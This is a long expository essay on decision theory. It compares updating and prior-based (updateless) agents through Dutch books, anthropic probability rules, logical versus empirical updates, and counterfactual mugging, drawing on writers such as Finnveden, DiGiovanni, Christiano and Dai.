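CDT with SIA avoids both mistakes, but a CDT agent betrays its exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and is worse at coordinating with itself. The forum post *CDT=EDT=UDT* originally treated CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA as equivalent to UDT 1.0. A later correction, which credits Wei Dai, ranks UDT 1.0 first for coordination, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA last.

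*Operationalizing FDT* also describes a version of XOR blackmail that is harder for a prior-based agent to escape. Very early in life, before hearing of any of these theories, somebody finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect when she dies, so FDT gives her a direct reason not to do it. A prior-based EDT agent can refuse only by consulting its probabilities from before it found the proof.

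## Does mathematical reasoning cause the same trouble?

An agent that wants to act on its prior can hardly avoid learning from its own reasoning, even if it ignores its observations. Comparing two policies already takes some arithmetic, and the results change what the agent believes. One possible compromise is to give up empirical updates, which come from observations, but keep logical updates, which come from proofs and calculations. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes this compromise for FDT agents.

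### Why proofs might be exempt

In standard probability theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1 from the start because it holds in every possible world. Only a limited reasoner can be unsure about it. When such a reasoner finds a proof, it seems to be discovering what its prior should have been. An observation, by contrast, excludes worlds that really were possible. In Conitzer's coloured rooms example, Beauty loses money because she ignores an excluded world in which her bets do badly. A proof would exclude only impossible worlds, and it is not obvious why an agent should care about its losses in those.

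Finnveden accepts Christiano's argument against empirical updates but at first thought that logical updates might still be acceptable. Finnveden then found an example in which logical updates lead to the same kind of bad bet. The agents in this example find proofs themselves, and the proofs are always correct, whereas Christiano's copies rely on fallible calculators.

### A bet on two statements

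Finnveden simplified the example in April 2026. The agent considers two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, to be independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. X is the statement that both are true, so its prior probability is 1/4. Half of the agent's many copies try to prove Y1, and the other half try to prove Y2. Every copy that works on a true statement proves it, and no copy has time to try both.

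Suppose there are 100 copies, and one of them has just proved Y1. Given Y1, X is true if and only if Y2 is, so the copy's probability for X rises to 1/2. Somebody offers the same bet on X to this copy and every other copy that has found a proof. If the copy were alone, the worst odds it would accept would be even.

But the copy sees those who proved Y2 as being in the same position as itself, and expects them to choose as it does. If X is true, all 100 copies have found proofs and all 100 win. If X is false, Y2 is false, so only the 50 who worked on Y1 have proofs, and only those 50 lose. For a bet that wins w or loses l, the copy calculates

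EU(accept) = 0.5 × 100 × w − 0.5 × 50 × l

This is positive whenever l is less than 2w, so the copy will risk up to $2 to win $1.

To see what this policy does under the prior, take a bet that risks $1.50 to win $1:

| | Both true | Only Y1 true | Only Y2 true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Copies who bet | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total winnings | $100 | −$75 | −$75 | $0 |

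The average over all four cases is a loss of $12.50. A copy that has proved Y1 considers only the first two columns, which average a gain of $12.50. By the prior, accepting is worthwhile only if l is less than w. At the updating agent's limit, where l is twice w, the copies would lose $25 on average.

Three of the four columns describe impossible worlds, since Y1 and Y2 each have a fixed truth value. But the copies could play this game with many different pairs of statements. If the prior is well calibrated, both statements will be true in about a quarter of the pairs and exactly one will be true in about half. The copies will then lose an average of $12.50 per pair in the actual world.

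The prior odds on X are 1 to 3. A copy that proves its own statement moves to even odds, and counting the other bettors then doubles the odds to 2 to 1. Choosing a different rule for self-locating belief doesn't help. Exactly 50 of the 100 copies have a proof of Y1 whether or not Y2 is true, so SIA, minimal SSA and SSA over all the copies agree that X has a probability of 1/2.

### A Dutch book with proofs

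In May 2026, Finnveden turned the example into a Dutch book. The bookmaker offers each copy one bet before it starts work, and another if it finds a proof:

| | X is true | The copy's statement is true, but X is false | The copy's statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Second bet | 0.7 | −1.2 | no offer |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

Before it starts, a copy assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the first two columns. The first bet is therefore worth 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 to that copy alone, or 2.5 to all 100 copies together, so the copy accepts the bet.

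Once a copy has a proof, it gives X a probability of 1/2. If X is true, 100 copies win 0.7 each, and if X is false, 50 copies lose 1.2 each. The second bet is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, so the copy accepts again. Over the two bets, it loses 0.3 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false.

A copy that fails to find a proof neither wins nor loses, so the two bets together never make money but do not always lose it. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a charge of 0.04 to the first bet, which the copy pays if its statement is false. This lowers the value of the first bet from 0.025 to 0.005, so the copy still accepts it.

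A prior-based agent values the second bet at 0.25 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = −12.5 and refuses it. A CDT agent that has updated on its proof also refuses, because it considers only its own winnings and values the bet at 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.25. Finnveden gives this contrast as a large part of the reason for being less happy with EDT than before. An EDT agent that updates misses opportunities that acting on the prior would have offered, and it can also do worse than a CDT agent.

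### Whom the agent is correlated with

One reply to Finnveden points out that the Dutch book is almost identical to the one against Conitzer's two Beauties, who share a bank account. Proving Y1 corresponds to White waking up, and proving Y2 to Black waking up. At least one Beauty always wakes, but both statements may be false, so the probabilities differ and the bookmaker has to adjust the stakes. In both cases, the updating agent accepts odds twice as long as the prior recommends.

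Another reader concluded that it makes no difference whether the evidence is a proof. Suppose Y1 and Y2 are independent claims about cosmology, for instance one about the value of the universe's expansion rate and one about the value of its density of ordinary matter. Half the copies perform a decisive experiment on Y1 and half on Y2. Both values are the same for every copy, so the numbers in the example don't change.

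The agent's choice depends on which other copies it expects to choose as it does. Suppose a copy that has proved Y1 counts only the others that have proved Y1. It then expects 50 winners if X is true and 50 losers if X is false, so it bets at even odds at most, as the prior recommends, and refuses the second bet.

In the calculator bet, the agent goes wrong even if it counts only copies with exactly the same evidence, because that evidence is more common when the statement is true. A valid proof, however, is available to everyone who looks for it or to nobody, so learning Y1 gives the agent no information about how many copies have also proved it. The agent counts its evidence twice only if it includes copies that have proved something else.

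An agent might doubt that it is so closely correlated with people who know a different theorem, since a proof could change how somebody thinks more than the colour of a room would. Let r be the agent's confidence that the copies with the other proof will choose as it does. The agent will then risk at most $2r to win $1. Finnveden's second bet requires risking about $1.71 for each $1 of possible winnings, so the agent accepts it only if r is above about 86%. But a bookmaker could design a similar pair of bets for any r above 1/2, because the agent would still risk more than $1 to win $1.

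### How much weaker the argument is

Finnveden considers the problem with logical updates "somewhat less bad" than the one with empirical updates, partly because the lottery plan seems to have no logical counterpart. An agent that updates only on proofs would still put its chance of winning at 1% however many copies it planned to make, since their existence proves nothing about the ticket. Making copies also cannot make a false statement provable.

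How strongly this supports logical updates depends on why the lottery plan is a mistake. If Clifton is right that the mistake is choosing actions for the news they bring, the lottery is not good evidence against empirical updates, and the two kinds of update are more alike than Finnveden suggests.

Finnveden also thinks the situation in the example is uncommon. An agent will more often have unreliable empirical evidence about a mathematical fact than have proved one part of a compound statement while its copies have proved the other. The error is also smaller than in the calculator bet, since the updating agent's limit here is only twice the prior-based agent's, rather than 99 times as high.

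However, the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for checking whether a large number is prime, can also give different copies different logical evidence, as proofs of compound statements can. The user picks a random smaller number, called a base, and does a calculation with it. A prime passes with every base, while an odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of them. Suppose that a number has a 50% chance of being prime and would pass with exactly a quarter of the bases if it were composite. Each copy picks its own base and does the calculation correctly.

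If the number passes a copy's test, that copy gives it an 80% probability of being prime. The copy also expects four times as many copies to have had the same result if the number is prime as if it is composite. It therefore accepts odds of up to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 that the number is prime, while the prior-based limit is 4 to 1. These are the same squared odds as in the calculator bet, although every calculation here is correct. The copies have used different bases, but they have little reason to think that the choice of base affects how they bet. Partial evidence of this kind is common in mathematics, so the problem is harder to dismiss as rare.

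An agent's own reasoning can be unreliable too. Suppose each copy works out the answer to Christiano's question in its head and is right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes. If it updates on the result, it will accept odds of 9,801 to 1. If it used an equally reliable calculator and did not update on the display, it would accept at most 99 to 1. An agent that makes logical updates but not empirical ones has to treat two equally reliable answers differently, depending on whether it did the calculation itself. *Operationalizing FDT* accepts that its proposal requires a boundary between internal reasoning and an external calculator, and calls that boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

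### Beliefs that every copy needs

An agent must believe some things before it can follow EDT at all, and one reply to Finnveden argues that at least these beliefs are safe to learn. If an agent needed Y1 to reason about its choice, a copy that knew only Y2 could not reason in the same way, so the two would not be correlated. The beliefs an agent needs must therefore be ones that all its correlated copies share, whereas the example depends on a belief that they do not share.

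Finnveden replies that this works only if all correlated EDT agents start from the same core of beliefs, which would probably mean that they all have the same prior. If two agents instead built their priors from somewhat different sets of statements but still made similar choices, they could count the same reasoning twice while building those priors. A bookmaker could not exploit this, because the agents would have no earlier betting odds for the later ones to contradict, but Finnveden still thinks it would be a bad sign. A realistic agent would also have to keep refining its prior after it started to act, and it might then become inconsistent over time.

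### Bets on other questions

Another commenter initially favoured giving up both kinds of update, but came to doubt that an updating agent would bet badly on the two statements. In a large universe, similar agents are betting on many other questions. An agent that has proved Y1 knows nothing about the answers to those questions, so it uses something like the prior to evaluate its influence on those bets, even though it has updated on its own proof.

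Suppose that M other groups of 100 copies face the same kind of bet on unrelated pairs of statements, and that all of them choose as the agent does. At $1.50 to $1, the agent expects its own group to gain $12.50 and each of the others to lose $12.50. The most it will risk to win $1 is now

(M + 2) / (M + 1)

The amount is $2 if there are no other groups, $1.50 if there is one, and about $1.01 if there are 99. The same reasoning applies to the calculator bet, where the limit is 9,801 to 1 with no other groups, about 289 to 1 with one, and about 101 to 1 with 99. So if this reasoning succeeds, it defends empirical updates as well as logical ones.

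Finnveden agrees that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying. The agent still has a reason to count its evidence twice, and avoids doing so only because that reason happens to be outweighed. If it became convinced that one decision had higher stakes than all the similar decisions elsewhere, it would again accept odds close to 2 to 1. The commenter replied that such a situation would have to be extreme, since an agent can nearly always suppose there are many more worlds it has not yet considered.

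## Are these choices really mistakes?

Someone who wants to keep updating can deny that an EDT agent would take the bad bets, as the commenter who pointed to bets on other questions did. Or they can say that the agent would take the bets and would be right to, a position DiGiovanni defends in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

In DiGiovanni's view, the complaints about double counting and Dutch books both depend on a "pragmatist" account of belief. On this account, an agent should accept an updating rule only if it chooses by the probabilities the rule gives and those choices meet some standard for good decisions, such as avoiding guaranteed losses. Pragmatists also think that nothing else counts in favour of one rule over another. So if an EDT agent with SIA loses on Briggs's bets, a pragmatist concludes that it should not have updated by SIA. DiGiovanni rejects both the requirement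 on updating rules and the claim that nothing else counts in their favour.

### Committing in advance

Whether Beauty loses to Briggs's bets depends on whether she can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Expected value on Sunday |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Accept only the Sunday bet | 1.5ε |
| Accept only the waking bets | −5 + 1.5ε |
| Accept everything | −5 + 3ε |

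If she can bind herself in advance, she commits to accepting only the Sunday bet, because she has nothing to update on yet, and the bookmaker gets nothing. If she cannot bind herself, she wakes thinking that the coin probably landed tails. The waking bet is then worth slightly more than nothing to her, whether or not she took the Sunday bet. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it. The two bets are bad for her together, but on waking she is choosing only whether to add the second.

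DiGiovanni argues that an agent can consistently endorse an updating rule and arrange not to use it, because under EDT an agent should pick the best available act, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable. An agent that has committed to refusing the waking bet can still believe that the coin probably landed tails and use that belief in the choices it has left.

This answers the charge that anybody can exploit an updating agent at will. But on Sunday, Beauty expects to end up about 5 worse off if she cannot bind herself, so she would pay almost 5 for a way to do so. If she acted on her prior, she would get the same result without paying. Also, a copy that reads its calculator before it has thought about such bets is too late to commit.

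A commenter on DiGiovanni's post argues that agents will often expect their later selves to choose badly by their present standards, without knowing enough to plan in detail. Such an agent should modify itself to always act on its prior. Its successors will do the same, so eventually agents that do not update will make nearly all the decisions in the universe. The commenter finds it strange that the correct way to choose should be one that almost nobody follows.

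DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should alter itself in this way, using the prior it has at that moment, but does not find the result strange. Those later agents would ignore their evidence because their predecessors bound them to, and an agent without such a predecessor has no reason to imitate them. Both sides therefore think an agent should stop updating on future evidence if it can, but they disagree about whether it should act on the evidence it already has.

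### A standpoint the agent has left

Some people hold as a basic principle that an agent's choices should be best according to its prior, whether or not it ever committed to anything. DiGiovanni does not claim to refute them, but sees no motivation for the principle if the agent no longer holds those prior beliefs or never did. When the agent is asked to pay in counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed, and the world in which it landed the other way does not exist. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that hears about the game before the toss should commit to paying, but one that is "born into" the problem, with the result already known, should keep its money.

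This applies more naturally to counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows which way the coin fell, than to the other cases. When Beauty wakes up in Briggs's version, heads and tails are both still possible. When a copy in a vast universe sees "true", X may still be false, and some copies see "true" either way. The prior-based agent in these two cases is not making a sacrifice for a world it knows to be unreal. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give worlds that are all still possible, so the defence of the long odds has to rest on the updated probabilities being the right ones to use.

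In an addendum, DiGiovanni cites Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality", which judges each moment of a person's life separately, as a precedent for judging a choice only from the agent's current standpoint. Several people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without any of them being irrational. Hedden sees no reason to treat the stages of one person's life differently, and so thinks that Dutch book arguments over time beg the question.

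However, Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday want the same things, as do Conitzer's White and Black. An EDT agent also doesn't treat her choice on waking as isolated, since she counts the money from her other waking in full. So she needs some further reason to ignore the plan she would have made for both wakings together.

### Beliefs that follow from bets

An agent could also avoid Briggs's Dutch book by changing its updating rule. DiGiovanni objects to this, and to giving up updating because of the calculator bet, for the same reason. Someone undecided between EDT and CDT would also have to be undecided between halfing and thirding, and DiGiovanni knows of no other subject in which beliefs about the facts should depend on an agent's views about how to act.

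The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, is similarly surprised that people adjust their beliefs to bet a certain way when they could just bet that way. This is an objection to adopting minimal SSA for the sake of the bets it leads to, but not to the prior-based agent, which bets that way and can still believe whatever the evidence supports.

DiGiovanni also offers an argument for updating that does not mention bets. To update on "I observe x", an agent needs the probability of that observation in each world w. This probability has two parts:

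P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × sum over observers i who see x of P(I am i | I exist, w)

Suppose that, before looking, the agent could equally well have been any of the T(w) observers in the world. If N(w) of them see x, the sum is N(w)/T(w). If the agent thinks it was bound to exist in any suitable world, it uses this factor, which gives SSA over all observers. If it thinks its chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, it multiplies by T(w), which leaves N(w), the factor in SIA. Minimal SSA comes from a different idea of what "I" means, on which the agent could not have been anyone else.

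The argument's disputed assumption is that the agent could have been any of the observers. DiGiovanni calls this plausible because "I" might refer to a first-person perspective rather than a particular person. A critic in the comments objects that calling the assumption plausible gives no one a reason to adopt it. DiGiovanni concedes that the other view has some merit and expresses "some sympathy" for minimal SSA. The argument still shows that someone could have a reason for SIA or SSA that is not about betting, which is enough to answer the pragmatist's second claim.

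The same critic compares combining SIA with EDT to mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red before the blue and another adds it after. Either works, but following both puts in twice as much red as needed. Likewise, the critic argues, Beauty can account for her two tails wakings in the probabilities or in the payoffs, but she makes a mistake if she does both. DiGiovanni replies that the two recipes have the same purpose, whereas SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. DiGiovanni also isn't trying to match the ex ante plan. The comparison therefore persuades only people who already think that the prior sets the right odds.

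### Ten people and a red jacket

DiGiovanni argues that an agent that does not update will not always meet that standard, even for people who accept it. The theorem that pairs EDT with minimal SSA assumes that agents with exactly the same evidence make the same choice, that agents with different evidence make no difference, and that the agent cares about its copies' winnings as much as its own. Conitzer's coloured rooms example violates the second assumption, because Beauty makes the same choice when she has different but symmetric information. DiGiovanni looks for the opposite case, in which agents have the same evidence but may not choose alike.

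The case adapts a thought experiment of Carlsmith's. Ten people close their eyes and enter a room, where screens hide them from each other. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the person God picked gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. God then offers everybody in a red jacket a bet that pays 1 + C dollars on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, accepting on receipt of a jacket is worth this much to each person:

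0.5 × 0.1 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 1

This is negative whenever C is below 9.

Now take somebody who finds herself in a red jacket and follows minimal SSA. Somebody was going to have this experience however the coin fell, so she leaves heads at 1/2. If the coin landed tails, nine other people are having the same thoughts, but she isn't sure that they will reach the same decision, since unconscious differences could affect it. Suppose that her accepting raises the probability that each of them accepts by r. If she cares about everybody's winnings, she values the bet at

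0.5 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × (1 + 9r)

and accepts whenever C is above 9r. With r at 0.5 and C at 5, she accepts. If all ten people do likewise, one person wins $6 on heads and ten people lose $1 each on tails, for an average loss of $2. A selfish person leaves the others out altogether and accepts for any C above 0.

An agent that updates by SIA or by SSA over all ten people gives heads a probability of 1/11. It accepts only if 1 + C is greater than 10 × (1 + 9r), so its threshold is 9 + 90r:

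| How strongly the others' choices follow hers (r) | Smallest C accepted with heads at 1/2 | Smallest C accepted with heads at 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, or she is selfish | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 54 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |

The ex ante threshold is 9 in every row. Keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 gives the right answer only if the correlation is perfect and she cares about everybody, while updating gives it only if there is no correlation or she is selfish. In intermediate cases, an agent who keeps it at 1/2 is too willing to bet, and one who updates is too cautious.

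Some people would defend the probability of 1/2 as a belief, regardless of how it affects the bets. Clifton compares Carlsmith's original case to drawing a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold 10 balls or 100. Drawing a ball is no reason to think the urn holds 100. Clifton thinks an agent should likewise treat itself as a random draw from the people in the actual world who have its evidence, which leads to minimal SSA.

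The jackets do not catch out an agent that acts on its prior. Before the toss, such an agent knows that on heads it will have only one chance in ten of facing the bet, and that the same is true of everybody else. If it cares about everybody's winnings, its score for accepting is

0.5 × (1 + C) × (0.1 + 0.9r) − 0.5 × (1 + 9r) = 0.5 × (1 + 9r) × (0.1 × (1 + C) − 1)

This is positive only if C is above 9, whatever r is. The bad choices come from putting the beliefs of minimal SSA into the updating agent's formula. Finnveden had similarly concluded from Conitzer's Dutch book that if even minimal SSA leads to a certain loss, an EDT agent should not do any kind of empirical updating. DiGiovanni's case is a good argument against repairing EDT with a special rule for beliefs, but it does not show that updating and acting on the prior are equally good.

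### Reasons and verdicts

Christiano's argument starts from the judgement that 99 to 1 is clearly the right limit in the calculator bet. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, denies that such a judgement can support a theory. Saying that an agent should refuse a bet means that it has decisive reasons to refuse, so any support for the theory must come from those reasons. A strong feeling about the answer can help people find reasons but is not itself a reason. DiGiovanni imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino because playing seems right, then assigns a high probability to winning because that would justify playing.

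DiGiovanni thinks the feeling could be a sign of a good reason that nobody has yet put into words only if such feelings had a record of being right, and people who work on these puzzles get very little feedback. A participant in the 2026 discussion raises a similar doubt about the calculator bet. Even if we have always lived in a universe full of copies, nobody has experienced the effects of many copies acting at once, so our intuitions about it may be poor.

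Finnveden, by contrast, thinks the errors occur in "very mundane situations" and look like avoidable accounting mistakes. The smaller examples support this view. Christiano's bet needs only a dozen copies, and Conitzer's example needs only two people with a joint bank account, which is close to ordinary experience.

Besides saying that the odds feel wrong, critics of updating can point out that the copies care about their total winnings, and that a policy of accepting the bet reduces that total over many statements. One commenter argues that the correct odds are the ones that systematically lead to winning. DiGiovanni replies that people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what winning is. In the calculator bet, 99 out of every 100 people who accept belong to a group that made money, although all the groups together lost money. Asking how well people in one's position do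 therefore gives a different answer from asking how well the policy does.

One possible reason, which *How to not do decision theory backwards* gives as an example, is that dynamic inconsistency is irrational. But DiGiovanni is suspicious of arguments that find fault only with a pattern of choices, because they don't show what is wrong with any single choice. DiGiovanni accepts that this objection would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments, including those that philosophers use to defend the laws of probability. A defender of updating can accept that too if updating is attractive in its own right, as DiGiovanni thinks it is. An agent that wants protection can keep its existing beliefs and also make commitments, which it would itself judge worth having.

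The method counts equally against a popular argument for EDT. Most people feel sure that they should cooperate with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the smoker with the harmless habit should smoke. DiGiovanni traces the first feeling to the fact that the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, and the second to the idea that deciding is not a matter of producing good news. These reasons are in tension, since cooperating with a copy can also look like producing good news. Someone who accepted EDT because it gets the Prisoner's Dilemma right would have to reassess it, starting from these reasons.

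### The cloning analogy

Another commenter in the 2026 discussion thinks the long odds in the calculator bet are correct for an EDT agent, and supports this with a story about cloning. An agent reads a single calculator with reliability Q, which displays "true". If the display is right, somebody then makes N clones of the agent with probability P. If the display is wrong, the probability is 1 − P. The agent and any clones all face the same bet on X.

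The reading makes the odds on X equal to Q/(1 − Q). When N is large, nearly all the money depends on the clones, who are P/(1 − P) times as likely to exist if X is true. For a bet that wins w or loses l, the agent should therefore accept if

l / w < Q/(1 − Q) × P/(1 − P)

If Q is 90% and P is 80%, the limit is 9 × 4 = 36 to 1. This does not look like double counting, because the agent has learned both that X is probably true and that, if it is, many others will probably share in the winnings. If Q and P are both 99%, the limit is 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. The commenter suspects that the calculator bet looks like a mistake only because the same percentage happens to appear twice.

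Finnveden replies that the two cases differ ex ante. To see how, take 20,000 statements, half of them true, and ignore the few agents in the story who are never cloned:

| | Cloning story | Calculator bet |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bets on true statements | 9,801N | 9,900N |
| Losing bets on false statements | N | 100N |
| Limit that breaks even | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

In the cloning story, a false statement leads to N losing bets only if two unlikely things happen. The calculator has to make a mistake, which it does for 100 of the 10,000 false statements, and then somebody has to clone the agent, which happens in one of those 100 cases. In the calculator bet, N copies read N calculators, so about 1% of the copies see "true" every time the statement is false. The calculator's reliability and the share of copies who see the right answer are the same fact, so nobody could change Q in this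 bet without changing P.

The analogy still has some force. If an agent gives X a probability of 99% in both cases, it also expects the same numbers of winners and losers in both, so its current beliefs give it no grounds for treating the cases differently. Somebody who trusts those beliefs will accept the long odds in both cases. Anybody else will think the beliefs no longer reflect something important, which is whether a lone reader had to be lucky to get that reading or the universe was bound to contain somebody who got it.

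The commenter agrees that double counting is possible, but thinks it would occur only if the agent also applied SIA after updating on the display, which would bring the odds to about a million to one. Finnveden answers that every empirical update already depends on a rule for self-locating belief. Minimal SSA gives X a probability of 99% in the cloning story, where only one agent reads a calculator, but leaves it at 1/2 in the calculator bet, where somebody sees "true" either way. An agent that reaches 99% in the calculator bet must already be using a rule like SIA. Minimal SSA also leads to the ex ante limit in both cases, so the analogy does not show that EDT by itself favours the long odds.

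### Everybody who bets on unfamiliar questions

The reply from bets on other questions defends updating in a different way, because it implies that an updating agent would refuse the long odds. In its example, somebody who doesn't know whether iron's atomic number is 26 or 27 looks it up and learns that it is 26. She may now doubt that worlds where it is 27 are possible, or that anybody could live in them, and she need not care about copies there. But she can still see her choice as evidence about people elsewhere whose bookmakers asked a different question, such as whether the number is 25 or 26. She knows no more about those bets than she knew about her own before she looked.

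Finnveden works out what this would mean for a version of counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks for money and explains that it would have given a reward if iron's atomic number had been 27, but only to someone who would pay now. An updating agent gains nothing from this predictor by paying. However, if other predictors are playing the same game with other facts, about half of the players are due a reward that depends on whether they would have paid in the losing position. The agent's payment is evidence that those players would have paid, so the agent pays.

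The reply also addresses Conitzer's coloured rooms. To an updating Beauty in a white room, the opposite bet is worth 4. By her prior, the policy of accepting it is worth −3, and she expects it to be worth the same to any Beauty in an unrelated experiment whose room she cannot see. Suppose she cares equally about all the Beauties, herself included, and the others choose as she does. With one other Beauty, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, so she accepts. With two, it is 4 − 6 = −2, so she refuses.

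Finnveden's objection, that only a "contingent fact" about the relative stakes prevents the double counting, is easy to put in numbers. In the calculator bet, let K be the combined stakes of all the other correlated bets, as a multiple of the stakes in the agent's own. The agent's limit is then

99 × (0.99 + 0.5K) / (0.01 + 0.5K)

If the agent's own bet is ten times as important as all the others together, K is 0.1 and the limit is about 1,716 to 1. At K = 0.01 it is about 6,567 to 1, so the agent would bet most recklessly on its most important decisions. Imperfect correlation has the same effect as lower stakes, so an agent that is only loosely correlated with people betting on other subjects also gets less protection.

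The commenter doubts that ordinary betting rules would apply to a decision like that. They first suggested thinking of an agent as a group of subagents, one for each way that Y1 and Y2 could turn out. A bet moves money between the subagents, which they accept as long as they care about each other. If the agent would stop caring about a possibility as soon as a proof ruled it out, the subagents would have no reason to agree to such transfers, and the agent would stake a quarter of its wealth on X whatever the odds. The commenter later dropped this idea and made a simpler point, that with so much at stake, utility might no longer rise in proportion to money.

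That would change which bets the agent accepts, but its choices after updating would still differ from those it would make using its prior. Suppose only the agent's own bet matters. Whatever the total gain and the total loss are worth to it, updating on the calculator multiplies the weight of the gain relative to the loss by 99. After looking at the display, the agent will still accept some bets that it would have told every copy to refuse beforehand.

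## What does an agent commit to by acting on its prior?

In most of the cases so far, an agent that acts on its prior only has to turn down bets that looked bad beforehand. But the same rule can require it to pay when it knows it will get nothing in return, or to keep following a plan based on a mistake. Anyone who adopts the rule to avoid double counting has to accept these consequences too.

### Choosing the policy first

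In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. S receives a string of data X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an answer. Dai treats the world as a computer program that runs S somewhere inside it. S has a list of programs the world might be, with a probability for each program and a utility for each way the programs could run. It picks the answer to X with the highest expected utility over the whole list. Copies and predictors need no special treatment, since they are other places where a program runs S or something that gives the same answers.

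S can ignore any program that does not depend on how it would answer X, without a separate step of updating. It must still count a program in which somebody predicts that answer, even if S never receives X there.

UDT 1.1, the later version that chooses a whole policy at once, is easier to write down. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

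where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm follows f. The algorithm finds the best policy before it receives any input. After that, it only has to look up what the policy says about the input it gets.

Dai uses an urn example to show that such an agent can still learn. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the algorithm states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls: 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the first two were red. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same probabilities.

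### Paying after the coin has landed

The two kinds of agent choose differently in counterfactual mugging, a problem introduced by Nesov (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

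0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. In the proof that the two rules usually agree, the worlds without the agent's evidence added the same constant K to the score of every act. Here they add $5,000 to the score of paying and nothing to the score of refusing.

Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again. It hears about the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so hardly any other versions of the agent could collect the prize.

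Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor for paying to be better. If it is right with probability p, paying is worth 0.5 × p × $10,000 − $50, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000, because Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. Paying is worth more whenever p is above 50.5%.

An EDT agent that heard about the game before learning the result would bind itself to pay. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent would do so only if it could commit before Omega examined it, because after that its commitment could no longer affect the prediction. Some philosophers think a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If the principle is rejected,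 an updating agent's lack of a chance to commit does not by itself excuse its refusal to pay.

A commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin landed heads and Omega kept the $10,000 because it predicted a refusal on tails. The commenter argues that anybody would then wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. An updating agent can agree that it would have been better off with that disposition and still ask why it should pay now that it knows the coin landed tails.

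Another forum writer tries to answer this with a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that cares about its counterfactual selves always ends up with $9,900, and the writer thinks an agent that doesn't care about them always ends up with nothing. But an updating EDT agent would probably pay here too. Because the two situations are symmetrical, paying on heads is evidence that it would have paid on tails, and it receives the reward in the actual world. The symmetrical game therefore gives an EDT agent no reason to care about worlds it has ruled out.

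An updating agent might also pay in Nesov's original game if it thinks it could be inside Omega's prediction. Suppose Omega predicts the agent by simulating it, and does so only when the coin lands heads. Then exactly one observer sees tails in each world, the simulation if the coin landed heads and the real agent if it landed tails, so both SIA and minimal SSA leave the probability of heads at 1/2. If the agent wants the real agent to be rich, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as under the prior. Acting on the prior and acting on current beliefs lead to different choices only if the agent is confident that it is not a simulation, or doesn't care about the real agent's money.

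### Whom the payer cares about

Christiano regards such cases as questions about values or identity. He compares them to the two copies with buttons, where A can give up $1 so that B gains $2. Before the copies know which is which, each expects to gain 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 from a policy of pressing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that sees tails is in A's position, and the agent that would have seen heads is in B's.

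If both copies exist and both want the most happiness overall, they have no conflict, and A presses regardless of what it knows. The same is true of the mugging if Omega plays with many copies and tosses a separate coin for each. Half lose $100 and half gain $10,000. An agent that has seen tails and cares about all the copies will pay, even if it updates, because its payment is evidence that Omega predicted the copies who got heads would have paid on tails.

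The case is harder when only one of the two exists. Christiano suspects that the problem is the word "exist". If B receives money because of what A decides, then something must be doing A's reasoning, and it is unclear in what sense A does not exist. This argument is persuasive if Omega has to reproduce the agent's thoughts to predict what it will do, but less so if Omega can predict this from a personality test.

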